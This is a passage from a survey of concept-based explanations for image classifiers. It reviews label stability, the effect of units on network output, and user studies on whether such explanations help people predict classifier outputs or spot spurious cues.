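To measure this instability, they use the 100 random samples described earlier, each as large as the original probe dataset, and count how often each label scores highest. They then add labels to a set, from most to least frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 samples. This gives the unit a short list of plausible labels instead of a single one.

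| Network | Method | Runs won by the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer | Network dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt | Network dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

Network dissection is the more stable method on two of the networks but by far the less stable on ConvNeXt. Stability alone is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since a method that labelled every unit "object" would be perfectly stable.

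Yan and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right label. A label can be missing from the list only if it lost at least 95 of the 100 runs, which is very unlikely if it normally wins. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds all the others by some margin. In the Broden example, a lead of 0.08 would give the right label at least a 95% chance of winning each run, while a lead of 0.04 would give no guarantee.

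The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same probe images. If those images are biased towards the wrong label, most of the runs will be too. The list is therefore more useful for detecting unstable labels than for proving that it contains the right one.

### When a unit is active and what it does

All these tests check whether a label predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does to the network's output. Suppose two networks contain identical pet units. The unit raises the score for "dog" in one network, but the later layers don't use it in the other. The label "pet" is equally correct in both. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the effect on the output just as important, and suggest that a unit may need a separate explanation for it.

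A test by Oikarinen and Weng partly connects the two. They replaced a unit's activation on each image with the value predicted from its label and measured how much the network's loss changed:

score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations) / (change in loss with the unit's average activation)

A perfect prediction of a unit's activations scores 1, and predicting the unit's average activation for every image scores 0. In the last block of a ResNet-50, network dissection's labels averaged 0.017, CLIP-Dissect's 0.022 and linear explanations 0.073. On average, all three methods' labels predict activations poorly, even though many of them fit the images that activate their units most.

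A high score would still not show which classes the unit affects, because the loss combines its effects on all classes. Ablation can show this, as it did for AlexNet's bed unit, but it removes the unit's response to everything, not just to beds. One could combine the two methods by replacing the bed unit's activation with a value that depends only on whether the picture contains a bed. If the network still recognised bedrooms as well as before, the unit's response to beds would be enough to explain its contribution to that class.

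## Do these explanations help people understand a classifier?

A correct explanation may still be of little use, because a reader can recognise the concept it shows without being able to predict the network's output or find a fault. ACE ranked the players' jerseys first for the class "basketball". A reader may see that the image pieces show jerseys but not know how the network would label a picture of a volleyball team. Even someone who could predict that label might not regard the reliance on jerseys as a fault.

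### Recognising a concept

People usually do well when they only have to recognise a concept, as they did in ACE's odd-one-out test. Researchers still rely on such tests. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, say which candidates they recognise, and describe those in a word or two. *ConEx* then measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

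In a study of FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable each concept looked on a five-point scale. Volunteers saw some concepts with the relevant pixels highlighted and others without. Highlighting helped most with concepts from early layers, raising their scores by about half a point on average. But a volunteer who gives a concept five points may still have misunderstood it.

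Ramaswamy and colleagues tested recognition and prediction with 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Their explanations were weighted sums of concepts. In one example with 37 concepts, the score for "bedroom" is 4.2 for a bed, minus 1.5 for a coffee table, plus 1.3 for sky, and so on.

Each person saw ten images. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in the image. The ticks determined a score for each of four classes, and people then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. The figures after ± are standard deviations:

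| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Output predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time, so all four groups learned something. The advantage of 8 concepts over example images is only 4.8 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

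For the concept groups, the researchers used each person's ticks to score the classes and counted the highest-scoring class as that person's prediction. They used only images for which correct ticks would lead to the network's answer, so any accuracy below 100% came entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. People would probably do worse on ordinary images, because the weighted sum sometimes disagrees with the network even when the ticks are correct.

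The researchers also showed people how often explanations of different lengths matched the network's predictions, and asked which length they preferred. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, the longest option, while 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The participants had little experience of machine learning, rating it at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Developers looking for a bug might accept longer explanations. The study tested only weighted sums, so it doesn't show how many ACE concepts or unit labels a person can handle.

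### Predicting the network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a stricter test of prediction and used it to evaluate saliency methods with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants study five images along with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predict its answers for seven new images. The new images come without explanations, so participants have to apply what they have learned. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Fel and colleagues later used the same test to compare CRAFT with ACE.

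The test has three tasks. One classifier tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorts leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third tells red foxes from kit foxes, and the researchers chose the images so that it is wrong about half of them. These are the average accuracies over the three rounds, including those for Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method:

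| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky task is the best evidence that concept explanations can help. With CRAFT, people predicted nearly all of the classifier's answers. The rule they had to learn was a fault, because it used the background, such as grass, to identify the animal. The result therefore suggests that explanations can also reveal faults.

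ACE helped less than Grad-CAM on both tasks where explanations were useful, so concepts are not always easier to learn from than heatmaps. But in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, people with saliency maps did little better than guessing. How much an explanation helps seems to depend heavily on the task.

The explanations may have made people worse at the fox task because they show sensible features of foxes, which encourages people to expect the classifier to be correct. Someone who identified every fox correctly and assumed that the classifier did too would score only 50%.

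Each concept method had only 22 to 32 participants per task. The figures for Grad-CAM and for no explanation come from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants between those conditions and the concept methods. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a similar test with a control group that sees no explanations.

Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which saliency methods would help people. They didn't test concept methods, but the result is a reason not to treat good deletion and insertion scores as evidence that people will understand an explanation.

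### Finding an unknown fault

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people directly which properties a network relied on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks that differ in leg position. The training pictures also linked each animal with certain colours and block shapes, and the network learned to use both. The researchers knew the right answers because they could change one property at a time and measure the effect.

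The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. One group saw concepts found by a version of ICE's matrix factorisation. A second saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, and a third saw pictures that changed gradually until the network's answer changed.

| Explanation | All five properties | Legs | Colour | Background |
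|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 32% | 46% | 32% | 19% |
| Sorted pictures | 81% | 86% | 59% | 96% |
| Changing pictures | 85% | 100% | 82% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Most of that group wrongly thought the background mattered, and more than half missed the legs, the property that defines the two animals. Some complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs were responsible.

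The test was hard for concept methods. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures so that several properties would share the same place, and they expected concepts to do worse than sorted pictures. They also had to drop ICE's rule against negative numbers, because their network's activations could be negative. Concepts might do better with a fault that has its own place in the picture, such as a logo. Still, sorting pictures by the network's output requires no explanation method, so any explanation ought to do better than sorting.

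Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied more visible faults in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on pictures in which a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it change more than 85% of its answers to that class.

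They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. They warned some of them about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
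|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency map) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network one point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have made them more doubtful. But their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, and an undecided user is unlikely to stop a faulty network from being deployed.

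TCAV depends on a warning because it tests only the concepts that someone supplies. In a network that estimates age from X-rays of the hand, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones, they found no significant difference between the faulty and sound networks.

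ACE finds its own concepts, but this only partly solves the problem, because it can find a tag only if the segmentation step cuts the tag out as a separate piece. Adebayo and colleagues found that this happened in only 25% of their examples, and that segmentation didn't work for stripes or blur. If the same share held for ACE's usual 50 photographs, only 12 or 13 would contribute a tag. With up to three pieces from each, the cluster would have fewer than 40 pieces, and ACE would discard it as too rare. But ACE found the red square that Sauter and colleagues planted in their tissue images, so the outcome depends on the cue and the settings.

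*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods by how well they reveal these cues. However, a measurable difference between the explanations of a sound network and a faulty one may be too subtle for a person to notice.

### Seeing a fault and not minding it

Even someone who sees the problem may not recognise it as one. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Five concept images accompanied each decision. If all five shared a property with the original picture, this meant that the classifier had used that property. Participants rated how well it had done its job, from 0 to 100:

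| Property | Same in all concept images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A good classifier should ignore the background, so people should have rated it higher when the background varied, but there was no significant difference. Five people rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, 14 preferred the same background, and 40 showed no clear preference. When the distance varied, the average rating was higher if the background stayed the same.

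The instructions had warned participants that concept images could be too similar, and the repeated backgrounds were easy to see. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have ignored the background because they judged how much each property matters for danger rather than what the classifier had learned. The participants were not railway or AI experts, who might have judged differently.

### Evidence from practice

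In all these studies, the researchers knew about the fault in advance. It is much harder to find real cases where a concept explanation exposed an unknown fault and someone then confirmed that they had fixed it. Kim and colleagues came close when they used TCAV to find that an eye-disease network disagreed with medical practice in a way a doctor wanted to correct. But they did not then correct the network and show that it made fewer mistakes on new patients.

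Models that base their predictions on a list of concepts are easier to repair, because one can delete a concept and retrain. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users of two such models marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. The instructions told them about classifiers that recognise wolves by the snow, and the researchers had added some potentially misleading concepts to one model's list. So these users were in much the same position as the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned.

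In medicine, it also matters whether the concepts are reliable enough to show to a doctor. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that alters parts of an image, records how the response for each concept changes, and fits a simpler model to predict those changes. The paper tests the audit on photographs of the retina, with concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. It compares concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with those from a vision-language model.

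Reliability varied with the concept and its source. MedSAM located concepts better, and the simpler model explained about 85% of the variation in its responses. The vision-language model's explanations were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image artefact. A doctor might therefore have reason to trust MedSAM on lesions and the vision-language model on vessels. The 85% figure shows only that the responses are predictable, so a system that consistently labelled a camera artefact as a lesion could score just as well.
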